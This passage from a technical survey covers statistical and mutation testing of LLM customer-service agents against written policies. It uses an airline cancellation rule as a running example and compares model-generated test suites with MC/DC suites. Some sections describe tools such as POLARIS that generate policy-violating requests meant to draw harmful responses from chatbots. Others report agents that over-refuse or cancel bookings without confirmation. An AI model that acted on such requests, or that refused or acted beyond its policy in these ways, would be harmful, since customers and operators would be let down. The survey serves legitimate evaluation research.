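Now suppose she compares the agent with an identical copy. Their verdicts on a test differ if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.028 × 0.972 = 0.0544. The probability that they differ on at least one of six tests is

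**1 − (1 − 0.0544)⁶ = 0.285**

An equivalent mutant is in effect such a copy, as long as the agent doesn't react to the changed wording. More than a quarter of equivalent mutants would therefore count as killed, although no test can detect them. More runs reduce the problem:

| Runs per test | Verdict is wrong | Identical versions differ on a given test | Identical versions differ on at least one of six tests |
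|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 69.6% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 9.8% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The tester can also choose to count a kill only when a test changes from pass to fail. With three runs per test, this lowers false kills from 28.5% to about 15% without any extra runs.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh used the majority of three runs in their workflow experiments. They ran the original workflow three times on each test, stored the majority result, and compared every mutant with it. Reusing the stored result saves many runs, but if that majority happens to be wrong, nearly every mutant will look different on that test. In the example above, the chance of at least one such error among six tests is 16%. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge that individual kills can be flaky. The full suite also came first and the random suite last in a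 smaller pilot, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, measured false kills. They trained 200 copies of an unmutated network that recognises handwritten digits, then repeatedly compared 20 copies with 20 others using an existing statistical test for kills. The test falsely reported a kill in 6% of these comparisons. When they removed about 9% of the training data, the test detected the change in only 45% of comparisons. They concluded that testers should estimate how likely a kill is, because a yes-or-no result depends too much on which copies they happen to train.

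An airline's tester can run the same kind of check by comparing the unchanged agent with itself before she plants any faults. If she finds many differences in this "null test", she needs more runs or a stricter definition of a kill. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test in its method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour.

### Averages hide unstable tests

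The calculation assumes that every test has the same 90% chance of passing, but the variation is often concentrated in some of the tests. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a coding agent on 32 cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. An average pass rate doesn't show how the probability of success varies from task to task, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

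Repetition helps less when the failures are concentrated in one test. Suppose the agent always gets five of the six tests right but gets the sixth right only 40% of the time. Its average is still 90%. With three runs per test, the majority verdicts for two identical versions differ 46% of the time, and nine runs per test reduce this only to 39%. For a test like the sixth, the tester should report the pass rate itself, because the majority verdict often changes when the suite is rerun.

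An average pass rate can also hide how much results vary on individual tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer's interface, one model passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between runs, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a benchmark of aircraft emergency procedures, two models each succeeded in about 59% of runs, but one handled 51% of the tasks correctly in all three attempts and the other only 43%.

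### More runs, paired comparisons and a threshold

The tester has to set the threshold for an acceptable pass rate before she sees the results, so that she can't pick one the agent happens to meet. Bhardwaj proposes three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate is at or above the threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, the verdict for an agent that is right in 90% of runs is inconclusive after 100 runs and a pass after 200.

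A few runs without an error are weak evidence that an agent's error rate is low. If the agent refuses correctly in ten out of ten runs, its true error rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below about 5% takes 59 runs without an error.

#### Comparing versions test by test

A tester could decide whether a mutant is dead by comparing the whole suite's average pass rate before and after the change, but adding tests that the fault doesn't affect shrinks the difference. In *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) found mutants of a digit-recognition network that a set of 800 tests killed and a set of 900 did not.

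Their remedy is to compare the versions separately on each test, using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely chance alone is to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In their example, the original is right in 17 of 20 runs and the mutant in 11. That probability is 8.2%, so the difference doesn't count as a kill at the usual 5% threshold. If the original were right in 18 runs, the probability would be 3.1% and the difference would count as a kill.

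But every additional test is another chance for a false kill, so Bhardwaj requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. With six tests, the strongest result must be one that chance would produce less than 0.8% of the time. This correction partly brings back the original problem, because adding tests again makes each kill harder to establish. It is still better than averaging, since the unaffected tests no longer dilute the difference.

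To find out whether an update made the agent worse overall, the tester should count the cases whose results changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test, which ignores every case that both versions pass or both fail. If the two versions are equally good, each remaining case is as likely to have improved as to have got worse.

Suppose the agent passes 45 of the 63 cancellation cases before an update and 38 after it. If the tester treats these as two unrelated totals, chance would produce a drop at least this large about 9% of the time. But if seven cases changed from pass to fail and none changed in the other direction, the probability of all seven changing in that direction by chance is 1 in 128, or 0.8%.

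This still overstates the evidence. The 63 cases are seven rule tests, each run in nine sets of circumstances, so a change in how the agent interprets one rule can change the results of several cases at once. *A Calibrated Instrument* handles a similar problem by treating all paraphrases of a question as one unit.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing cases whose results are unlikely to change, because they take resources to run without showing whether a model has got worse. That makes sense for general benchmarks but is risky for a policy suite. A test that the agent has always passed may be the only one that would reveal if the agent later stopped applying an exception in the policy.

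#### What the runs cost

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the change. Bhardwaj gives a standard formula for the number of runs of each version:

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates before and after the change. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real change, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.282. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% on one test then takes 215 runs of each version. For a fall from 90% to 10%, the formula gives three runs of each, though it isn't accurate for so few runs.

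A planted fault that the agent follows should produce the second kind of change. If the original passes a test five times out of five and the mutant fails it five times out of five, the probability of that split by chance is 1 in 252, which is still significant after the correction for six tests. Five to ten runs per test are therefore reasonable for mutants, while detecting slow deterioration after an update requires hundreds.

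Running seven tests 215 times on each of two versions takes 3,010 conversations. Bhardwaj puts a complex run of a leading model at $5 to $15, which would make the total about $15,000 to $45,000. But Yadav paid $3.17 for 1,120 airline conversations with a cheaper model, including the judging, and at that price the same comparison would cost about $9. For a small policy suite, cost may well be a poor reason to run each test only once.

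The tester can also save runs by checking the results after each run and stopping once the evidence is clear. In Bhardwaj's example of telling a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, this takes about half as many runs on average. The tester has to use a method designed for repeated checking, such as the sequential probability ratio test, because stopping an ordinary test at the first favourable result produces too many false alarms. She should also keep every transcript. Huo and colleagues note that reproducing an agent's failure requires replaying or at least logging its random elements, and that current testing frameworks offer limited support for this.

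### Seven faults in an airline agent

Yadav's experiment shows the effect of reporting only a suite's average. It tested the airline agent from τ²-bench, whose policy resembles the running example. A language model read the policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools, extracted 30 requirements, and invented eight types of customer. It then wrote three scenarios for each requirement: a normal request, an edge case, and a customer who is difficult but not malicious. Yadav compared these 90 scenarios with the benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks.

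Yadav planted seven defects, one at a time, and ran each scenario once per version. A suite counted as detecting a defect if its pass rate fell by more than ten points and the 95% confidence interval for the fall excluded zero. Both requirements were in the plan before the experiment.

The generated suite detected one defect and the hand-written tasks detected none. Random samples of 50 generated scenarios didn't reliably detect any defects, so the full generated suite may have detected one because of its size.

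#### The ceiling on what an average can show

Yadav explains much of this result with a limit on how far a fault can lower the average. Suppose b of a suite's N scenarios involve the faulty element and pass before the fault appears. However serious the fault is, it can lower the average through those scenarios by at most b/N, which happens when all b fail. The tester can calculate this limit from the first run of the unmodified agent.

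The table gives all figures in percentage points, and a negative fall is an improvement. A dash means Yadav reports no ceiling, usually because it was unclear which scenarios the defect could affect.

| Defect | Fall, hand-written | Ceiling, hand-written | Fall, generated | Ceiling, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 24-hour cancellation rule | −6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Reverse one condition | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
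| Remove the cancellation tool | −4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Rename a tool's parameter | 12 | – | 10 | – |
| Always transfer to a human | −2 | 10 | **14 (detected)** | 10 |
| Keep only the first 40% of the policy | 14 | – | 2 | 49 |
| Keep only the last four turns of the conversation | −8 | – | −4 | – |

Two of the falls on the hand-written tasks exceeded ten points, but their confidence intervals included zero. Of the five defects with a ceiling, four had ceilings of ten points or less on both suites, so the scenarios they were known to affect could not have lowered the average by more than the threshold. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a large fall either. Cutting the policy to 40% had a ceiling of 49 points on the generated suite, but the pass rate fell by only two points.

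Yadav's count of four depends on the threshold. With a threshold of five points, only the deleted rule is still limited in this way. But lowering the threshold would have added only one detection, the renamed parameter on the generated suite, because chance variation hid the other changes.

The same limit applies to a large airline suite. If nine of its 1,000 cases involve an insured traveller without a covered reason, those cases can lower the average by at most 0.9 points when an agent stops checking the reason. Bjarnason and colleagues saw larger differences between runs of the same agent.

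#### A broken tool that looked like an improvement

Seven of the 50 hand-written tasks needed the cancellation tool, and the agent had passed three of them. Without the tool, it failed all three, a loss of six percentage points, which is the most the ceiling allows. But its total rose from 25 passes to 27, because it gained a net five passes on the other tasks. The same thing happened when Yadav removed a retail agent's tool for exchanging items. Six affected passes became failures, but the total rose from 20 to 21 of 48.

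The missing tool can't plausibly have made the agent better at unrelated tasks, so the improvement was probably chance. Yadav then ran the seven airline tasks three more times each. The broken agent passed none of its 21 runs, but the original passed only three, all on the same task. Two of the original's three earlier passes had therefore been lucky. By majority verdict, the original passes one of the seven tasks, and the ceiling falls from six points to two.

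#### A deleted rule that no scenario covered

None of the 90 generated scenarios tested the 24-hour rule, so the suite could not detect that the rule had been deleted. The gap was visible in the suite's records, which list the requirement each scenario came from.

Thirteen of the hand-written tasks involved the rule, and deleting it raised the number of passes among them from two to six. Yadav attributes this to the original agent applying the rule too broadly and so refusing too many requests. That is plausible, but each task ran only once, and the later runs of the cancellation tasks show how misleading single runs can be. In any case, a test suite that reports only a total can't distinguish a harmless defect from one that breaks some cases and accidentally repairs others.

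#### A fault that affected unrelated scenarios

The one detected defect made the agent transfer every customer to a human. It reduced the number of passes by a net 13. Only nine of the 90 scenarios mentioned transfers, and they accounted for just one of those lost passes. The other 12 came from scenarios about other requirements, because an agent can transfer a customer during any conversation. The same defect lowered the pass rate by 17 points on the hand-written retail tasks, none of which involved the transfer rule.

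Coverage by requirement therefore predicted the reach of the removed tool but not that of the forced transfer. Yadav suggests also recording what the agent does in each conversation, such as calling a certain tool, refusing or transferring the customer. The forced transfer raised the share of hand-written airline conversations with a transfer from 36% to 84%, a change that is obvious before anyone grades the replies.

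The measured drop in pass rate also depended on the oracle. On the generated airline scenarios, it was 22 points with a judge model but only seven with the database check. An agent that transfers every user still passes the database check in scenarios where it should refuse.

#### How far the results go

The experiment is small, with only one version of each defect in the airline test, so the results don't show that suites generally miss deleted rules or removed tools. Yadav repeated only two types of defect on the retail agent, after seeing the airline results. A single model played the agent, the customer and the judge, so the three may share blind spots. With single runs, the confidence intervals for the hand-written tasks extended about 15 points in each direction, so a ten-point drop could easily go undetected.

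The ceiling is simple arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on these details. Its most likely source of error is the list of affected scenarios, as the forced transfer shows.

### Results for each rule and condition

The tester can avoid most of these problems by reporting every test separately. Here is an invented result for the seven cancellation tests from the previous section, with ten runs each:

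| Test | The traveller | Expected result | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00011 | is insured and ill | cancel | 10 |
| 01010 | is insured, has changed her mind, booked this morning | cancel | 10 |
| 00101 | is ill and uninsured, has a business-class ticket | cancel | 9 |
| 00001 | is ill and uninsured | refuse | 10 |
| 00010 | is insured, has changed her mind | refuse | **4** |
| 10011 | is insured and ill, has flown the first leg | refuse | 10 |
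| 11100 | has flown, booked this morning in business class | refuse | 9 |

The average pass rate is 89%, but more than half of the errors come from one test, in which the agent usually cancels for an insured traveller who has no covered reason.

The MC/DC pairs help to locate the cause. Test 00010 is paired with 00011, which differs only in the reason, and with 01010, which differs only in the age of the booking. If the agent were treating every booking as recent, it would also cancel in test 00001, but it refuses there every time. It is therefore probably mishandling the reason. A report by condition should give the results for both tests in each pair.

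The report should also list what the suite doesn't cover. For each rule and condition, the tester can give the number of tests that depend on it and the number of those the agent currently passes. The list should include rules with no tests and rules whose tests all fail already, because a new fault there can't lower the score. She can also list the mutants that survive.

Wrong grants and wrong refusals need separate totals, as they do for mutants. In the table, the agent wrongly cancels in 7 of 40 runs and wrongly refuses in 1 of 30. Agents can differ a lot in which of these errors they tend to make. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, separates cases where the agent should go ahead from cases where it should stop. Over three attempts, GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable when it should stop and steadier when it should go ahead, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed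 the opposite pattern.

The two errors may also need different thresholds, because travellers can ask again. If an agent wrongly cancels 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, a traveller who starts ten new conversations has a 65% chance of getting a cancellation she isn't entitled to. A traveller wrongly refused a cancellation can also try again, but she may not know she should.

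## How sets written by language models compare on coverage and validity

So far, the tester has taken the situations from a rule model and used a language model at most to write the messages. A language model can also choose the situations, though how much it chooses varies widely. Most current pipelines combine its suggestions with some fixed procedure, so it is better to place them on a scale than to sort them into two groups.

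### From an open request to a single target

The most open-ended approach is to give a model the whole policy and ask for test cases. The model chooses which situations to test and how many tests to write, and usually writes the expected results. *System Test Case Design from Requirements Specifications* (2024) describes an early trial in which ChatGPT wrote 10 or 11 tests for each use case (a description of one task that people do with the software). The trial found that 87.7% of the tests were valid. Some were redundant because ChatGPT didn't identify steps that two use cases shared.

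A tester can add structure by supplying a list of requirements and customer types, as Yadav did for the airline agent. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 1,800 candidate scenarios by writing templates for support tasks and pairing them with personas, such as a frustrated or vague customer. With a list, the tester can easily check that every requirement has a case, but the model still chooses the situation each case describes. For the insurance ground, it would probably begin with an insured traveller who has the flu, and the list doesn't require it to add one who has changed her mind.

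A graph of rules also records which rules belong together. A program picks a path through the graph, and a model writes a request that involves the rules on that path.

At the far end of the scale, a fixed procedure sets one target per test and the model only writes the request. *EDGEGEN* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts the rules from an agent's policy, lists combinations of them, and has a model write cases designed to violate each combination. *Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the branches of a decision tree as targets. For the branch "the flight is sold out, so look for a train", a model works out what would lead an agent there and writes a matching task. These tasks are training data, but a tester could write tests the same way. Using the rows of an MC/DC suite as targets would produce the suite from the previous sections.

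Some pipelines then discard every case that a strong model can't complete. Lyu and colleagues do this, and the customer-support benchmark kept only 500 scenarios that GPT-5.5 had handled successfully. The filter removes broken cases but can also remove hard ones. For example, if the strong model failed to check why an insured traveller was cancelling, the filter might discard the one case that reveals this mistake.

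### The case for letting the model choose

A language model can write thousands of test requests for a few dollars. The wording also tends to be natural, which matters when the system under test reads free text.

A model can also think of things customers do that a list of conditions such as F, H, B, I and R would not suggest. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that explores an agent by chatting with it and then writes tests. In one test, a customer asks to cancel a business-class trip, gives a reason, and withdraws the request in the next message, but the agent has already cancelled the $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. In another, a customer gives the wrong details for a replacement debit card, and the banking agent reads out the correct ones.

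There is also decent evidence from ordinary software that models write useful tests. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, tried ten model configurations with four prompts on 100 pieces of code. The average share of mutants killed ranged from 90.2% to 96.2% across the configurations, compared with 88.3% for human-written suites. The suites didn't all run on the same pieces of code, so this doesn't show that the models were better.

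In the same study, nearly every suite that ran covered almost all of the code, so coverage couldn't separate good suites from bad ones. The suites differed much more in whether they ran at all. The choice of model explained about four times as much of the variation in mutation scores as the choice of prompt, but together they explained less than 3% of it.

Giving a model a test design seems to improve validity more than coverage. In *From What to How* (2026), the share of DeepSeek-R1's acceptance tests that passed rose from 95% to 99% when the model received part of the design. The tests that models designed alone already covered about as much code as human ones.

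### IntellAgent's graph of rules

Levi and Kadar (2025), in *IntellAgent*, leave the choice of rules partly to a model and partly to chance. Their system works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o extracts the rules from the agent's prompt and rates the difficulty of each.
2. For every pair of rules, it scores from 1 to 10 how likely they are to come up in the same conversation.
3. A program picks a first rule at random, with equal chances for all, and then moves from rule to rule. The probability of each move is proportional to the score for that pair. It stops when the difficulties add up to a chosen total.
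4. GPT-4o writes a request that involves these rules, along with the database records behind it.
5. One model plays the customer. Another checks the customer's verdict and lists the rules that the conversation tested.

With 1,000 conversations for each of τ-bench's two domains, every extracted rule almost certainly appears. But the combinations of rules depend on GPT-4o's estimates of what is likely, so a rare combination may never appear. A path also lists rules rather than situations, so a path through the insurance ground and the exception doesn't specify whether the traveller has flown.

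Levi and Kadar's main evidence of validity is that six models' scores on IntellAgent correlate with their scores on τ-bench, at 0.98 for airline and 0.92 for retail. This evidence is weak because stronger models tend to do better on any reasonable test, and τ-bench's airline tasks have so many errors that Princeton HAL excludes nearly half of the tasks.

The paper gives no validity rate for the generated cases, and its worked example has visible faults. The customer wants to change her address to "A2", a placeholder that the model never replaced. Her account lists an order that is missing from the order records, and two versions of a yoga mat share one item number. An automated consistency check would catch the last two faults.

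*Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) makes coverage easier to count. Its pipeline took 882 rules from 30 invented companies and first recorded which rules could apply together. It found 232 such interactions, about eight per company. GPT-5.5 then wrote candidate queries from these records, and the final set has 900 queries. A tester can check which of the 232 interactions have a query, whereas IntellAgent's random paths don't produce such a list.

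### AgentEval and AdaT²: tests from conversations alone

AgentEval and its successor, AdaT², write tests without access to the policy. They chat with the agent, record how it behaves, and base the tests on the conversation records. This is useful to someone who can only chat with the agent.

Both target boundaries between requests that the agent must handle differently, such as requests about bookings made within the last 24 hours and requests about older bookings.

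#### How AgentEval chooses its targets

AgentEval turns the conversations into a graph. Each node is something the agent does, such as asking for confirmation, and each link is a customer action that leads to the next node. A model then writes tests for each node, for example by having the customer skip a step.

Lin and colleagues compared this with simpler prompts, using at most 50 tests per domain and averaging over five repetitions:

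| Average number of distinct boundaries covered | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation records only | 36.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 39.0 |
| Records and a summary of the graph | 41.0 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 37.4 |
| One node of the graph at a time | 46.0 | 42.6 | 38.8 | 42.4 |

Adding the graph to the prompt as a summary helped only in the airline domain. Making each node a target gave the highest average in every domain, but only the airline gain was clearly larger than the variation between repetitions. This approach did not take noticeably longer than the simple prompt.

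Lin and colleagues also planted 32 faults in the agents' policies, and AgentEval's tests detected 28 of them on average. But they planted each fault in a rule that at least one existing test involved, so rules that no existing test involved could not lower the score.

#### How AdaT² changes the method

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaT²* that a target node doesn't specify what the agent should do, so the model that writes the test has to supply the expected result. AdaT² instead targets statements that a model extracts from the agent's replies. If an airline agent says "I can't cancel this because you've already flown the first leg", the statement might be "If any part of the trip has been flown, the agent refuses to cancel".

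AdaT² writes a plain test from each statement. It also combines statements with 91 general instructions for changing a test, such as "omit one required input". In one domain, 126 statements and 91 instructions made 11,466 pairs, and a run can try only 400. The program therefore picks the statement that is least similar to those it has already used, then the instruction with the highest score:

**score = a × r × 0.5ᵐ**

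Here *a* is an optimistic estimate of the chance that the instruction applies to a statement, *r* is an optimistic estimate of how well the resulting tests turn out, and *m* is the number of times the program has already tried the instruction. The last factor keeps the program from using the same instruction every time. In the airline domain, writing 50 changed tests took about 52 attempts with this method and 75 with random choice. Several other learning methods did about as well.

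A test counts towards *r* as 1 if the agent passes, 0.5 if the result is inconclusive and 0 if the agent fails. This steers the program away from broken tests, but also from instructions that expose real faults. The harm was probably small, because 10 of the 12 runs in which a person confirmed a fault in the original agent came from the changed tests.

#### What the comparison found

Lin and colleagues compared AdaT² with their own new version of AgentEval, which had no limit on the number of tests, and with a model that received the conversations and a plain request for boundary tests. All three used the same conversations and the same model to write the tests. Another model then read the agent's prompt, code and documents and judged whether each expected result followed from them. The ranges cover the four domains:

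| | AdaT² | AgentEval | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests per domain | 276–300 | 83–91 | 83–126 |
| Expected result follows from the agent's documents | 62.7–83.3% | 47.7–68.1% | 52.1–78.8% |
| Expected result rests on general knowledge | 3.0–11.7% | 22.0–36.0% | 5.8–25.0% |
| Share of all tests that are valid | 74.3–88.3% | 82.2–90.4% | 72.2–84.6% |
| Documented boundaries covered | 71–147 | 64–82 | 49–84 |
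| Planted airline faults caught | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Planted retail faults caught | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

AgentEval has the highest share of valid tests in three of the four domains, but many of these tests check only common sense, such as whether the agent asks for a missing value. An airline may well want its agent to do that, but its policy doesn't require it, so such a test can't show that the agent follows the policy. The second row of the table is therefore the relevant one for a policy suite, and AdaT² leads there in every domain.

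These percentages depend on the model that judged validity. Its verdicts matched a human expert's on 85% of 60 sampled airline tests, while those of two other models matched the expert's on only about two thirds. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, since the same model judged all three suites.

AdaT² caught five faults that AgentEval missed, and missed none that AgentEval caught. If the suites were equally good, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all five favoured AdaT². But AgentEval's suites had less than a third as many tests, so even a real difference wouldn't show that AdaT²'s tests are individually better. For three of the airline faults, AgentEval had only 0, 3 and 1 tests on the affected boundary, while AdaT² had 7, 13 and 13. A larger AgentEval suite might have caught some of these faults.

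AgentEval caught 7 of the 16 faults in this later experiment, a much lower share than the 28 of 32 it caught in its own study. The two studies differ in their models and other details, but the choice of faults probably explains much of the gap. In the later experiment, the researchers defined the faults before running any tests on the faulty agents, and some of the faults affected rules that AgentEval's suites barely tested.

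The plain request caught more airline faults than AgentEval, and for equal numbers of tests it covered at least as many documented boundaries as AdaT²'s plain tests. Some faults were already in the agents. A person confirmed such faults in 12 runs of AdaT²'s 1,176 tests (1.0%) and 6 runs of AgentEval's 350 (1.7%), and the study lists 8 for the plain request's 409 (2.0%). These numbers are too small to rank the methods. The plain request's disadvantage is that the model stopped after 83 to 126 tests, on the grounds that the conversations supported no more.

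#### One side of most boundaries

AdaT² and AgentEval each tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of their documented boundaries. If every test of the 24-hour limit uses a recent booking, an agent that treats all bookings as recent will pass. An MC/DC suite can't have this gap, because its test pairs cover both sides of every condition.

Both tools also learn the expected behaviour from the agent under test. If an airline's agent has never checked the reason for an insured cancellation, it would probably tell customers that insured travellers can cancel, and AdaT² could turn that into a test that expects the mistake. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent follows its policy in most conversations. These suites are therefore better at detecting changes in an agent than at showing that it was right to begin with. All three suites also missed a retail fault that changed the accepted reasons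 for cancelling an order, which are similar to the covered reason in the running example.

### POLARIS: from policy to logic to requests

Lu and colleagues start from the policy text instead. Their system, POLARIS, processes the 16 company policies mentioned earlier and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulations:

1. A model splits compound clauses into single prohibitions. "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules.
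2. It translates each rule into a logical formula, which states that if certain facts about people, things and actions hold together, the request violates that rule.
3. A program joins the formulas into one graph, with people and things as nodes and actions as links. It merges near-synonyms such as "client" and "user", and a model adds plausible links that the policies don't mention.
4. The program takes random paths through the graph, and a model writes a request from each path.

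The whole process took under five hours and cost $70.52 for 28,660 requests, or about $2.50 per thousand. Half the cost was for the graph, which the tester can reuse. Further requests cost $0.94 per thousand.

#### How accurate the translation is

A language model judged an average of 92.06% of the formulas to be logically correct, ranging from 77.8% for one of the Chinese regulations to 100% for several companies' policies. Human experts checked a narrower step, the extraction of people and things from 50 clauses. POLARIS matched their labels exactly in 84.7% of cases, and in 90.1% when synonyms were counted as matches.

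POLARIS then discards formulas that are badly formed or contradictory. Lu and colleagues argue that this nearly eliminates the effect of the remaining errors. That seems too optimistic, because a formula can drop a condition from a rule, and so misstate the policy, without being contradictory.

Removing the logic step and giving a model the raw policies lowered the share of requests that matched the intended prohibition from 92.9% to 88.9%. The logic step thus eliminated about a third of the off-target requests, a useful but modest gain. Even with it, a batch of 28,660 would contain about 2,000 off-target requests. The LEST study found that such cases can make up most of the apparent failures when the system under test is good.

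The graph also modestly increased coverage. Lu and colleagues measured what share of the requests in ten existing sets of harmful requests had a close match in their own set. The graph raised the average from 93.2% to 94.9% under the loosest definition of a match, and from 55.1% to 60.5% under the strictest. These figures measure the range of topics, not whether the requests test each part of a rule.

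#### Why 100% clause coverage is a weak result

POLARIS produced at least one violating request for every rule, so its clause coverage is 100%. With 28,660 requests, anything less would be surprising. The percentage counts only the rules that the model extracted, so a prohibition it overlooked doesn't lower the score.

A more serious weakness is that the criterion does not require the set to include any permitted requests, so a chatbot that refuses everything would pass the whole set. For the cancellation policy, the same approach would produce only travellers whom the agent must refuse and leave out all 13 situations in which it should cancel. A system can also ignore one of a rule's conditions and still pass, as it can with the four cases that touch every clause of the cancellation policy.

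POLARIS could fill this gap with the formulas it already has. Each formula lists the facts that together make a request a violation. Changing a violating request so that one of these facts is false gives a request that the rule no longer prohibits. If no other rule applies, the two requests form an MC/DC pair.

The evidence that the requests expose failures comes from six models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Vicuna, all small and old by current standards. POLARIS drew more harmful responses than any other set from five of the six, while the existing SOS-Bench drew more from Llama 2. Lu and colleagues compared the number of harmful responses, not the rate, which favours larger sets. They matched the number of requests only for the automated baseline, so the advantage over fixed benchmarks partly reflects size.

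### The closest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to compare a model-written test set with decision-table, MC/DC or combinatorial tests for the same prose policy. Sorokin and colleagues included a combinatorial suite, but it varied features of requests that they hadn't derived from a policy. A survey, *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), describes a benchmark that measured the MC/DC coverage of tests from six models on 25 requirements. These coverage measurements don't show how the models' tests would compare with a suite built to satisfy MC/DC.

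Two studies come fairly close, and they seem to disagree.

#### Long regulations

*Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (Xue, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes RAFT, a system applied to the rulebooks of six stock exchanges, each with 104 to 289 rules. RAFT has three models propose a vocabulary for the domain and keeps the terms that at least two of them agree on. A model then rewrites each rule in a fixed if-then format, and a grammar checker sends badly formed rules back for correction. Finally, a program derives tests by splitting inputs into classes and testing the boundary values of numbers, two standard specification-based testing techniques.

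The researchers compared RAFT with three test engineers, an older system called LLM4Fin, and models that wrote tests directly from the rulebooks. They scored everything against test cases that companies in the industry use:

| | Generated tests that match an industry test | Industry tests reproduced | Business scenarios covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 92.4% | 95.6% | 87.3% |
| RAFT | 90.6% | 93.2% | 86.5% |
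| LLM4Fin | 68.6% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| Models working directly | 16.4% | 38.1% | 35.5% |

Working directly also cost more, averaging $12.34 versus $2.84 for RAFT, because the models wrote about ten times as much text. Experts then needed two to four hours to correct the result, compared with about one hour for RAFT's.

The very large gap probably overstates the difference in quality. A test that matches no industry test may still be correct, and RAFT's vocabulary and rule format draw on existing test cases, so its output may resemble the industry's style more closely. The share of industry tests reproduced is stronger evidence of a difference. The direct models, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, missed more than 60% of the industry tests, though newer models may do better.

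RAFT's own translation also needs checking. One exchange rule defines a block trade as at least 10,000 shares or stock with a market value of at least $200,000. The published formula replaces "market value" with "price". It also joins its conditions with "and", except for the last, which it joins with "or", and it uses no brackets. If "and" binds more tightly, as it usually does, any order at a price of $200,000 would satisfy the formula, whether or not it is a block trade. Xue and colleagues' boundary tests could easily inherit this kind of grouping fault.

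#### Short use cases

*LLMCFG-TGen* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used 60 short use cases. A model turns each one into a graph of steps and branches, a program lists every path through the graph, and a model writes one test per path. The reference graphs, which three doctoral students drew by hand, have 160 paths in total.

With GPT-5.4, this method produced 159 tests, while simply asking the model for tests produced 339. Many of the extra tests were single-step fragments. The counts for Claude Opus 4.6 were similar, at 161 and 333.

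With Claude Opus 4.6, the simple request covered slightly more than the path method (94.05% compared with 93.37%), but it produced more irrelevant and duplicate tests. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, the simple request had the lowest share of irrelevant tests. For the other three models, listing the paths gave the best coverage. A language model calculated all these scores, so differences of less than a percentage point mean little.

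#### Why the results differ

The length of the text is a likely reason. Yang and colleagues' use cases average fewer than three paths each, and a strong model can find those without help. A stock exchange's rulebook needs hundreds or thousands of tests, and a model that writes them in one pass has no record of what it has left out. The models in the use-case study were also newer, and the two studies measured coverage differently.

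This suggests that a strong model would cover every clause of a one-sentence rule like the airline's without any special method. A list of targets should matter much more for twenty pages of such rules. Neither study shows how well models find the situations that MC/DC adds, in which a single condition decides the outcome.

### Scoring a model-written set against the rule model

A tester who already has a rule model can make the missing comparison for her own policy without using an agent. A second reader recovers the five digits from each case, as in the validity check, and a program then calculates which planted faults the set would catch.

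Here is an invented set of eight cases that a model might plausibly write for the cancellation policy:

| The traveller | Situation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| booked this morning and has changed her mind | 01000 | cancel |
| has a business-class ticket and a postponed meeting | 00100 | cancel |
| is insured and has the flu | 00011 | cancel |
| is insured and worried about a hurricane | 00011 | cancel |
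| booked in business class this morning and has changed her mind | 01100 | cancel |
| has an old economy ticket, no insurance and no covered reason | 00000 | refuse |
| is insured and ill, but has flown the first leg | 10011 | refuse |
| has flown out in business class and wants to cancel the return leg | 10100 | refuse |

The set looks thorough. It touches every clause, includes three refusals, and catches five of the six faults from the section on mutants, compared with three for the first MC/DC suite.

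The model's set isolates only three of the five conditions. It has no case where a traveller has only insurance or only a covered reason, and nothing else would allow her to cancel. The set therefore misses the fault that changes "insurance and a covered reason" to "insurance or a covered reason", and an agent that never checks the reason can get a perfect score. If the model is asked to add two cases, 00010 and 00001, the set catches the sixth fault and completes the MC/DC pairs.

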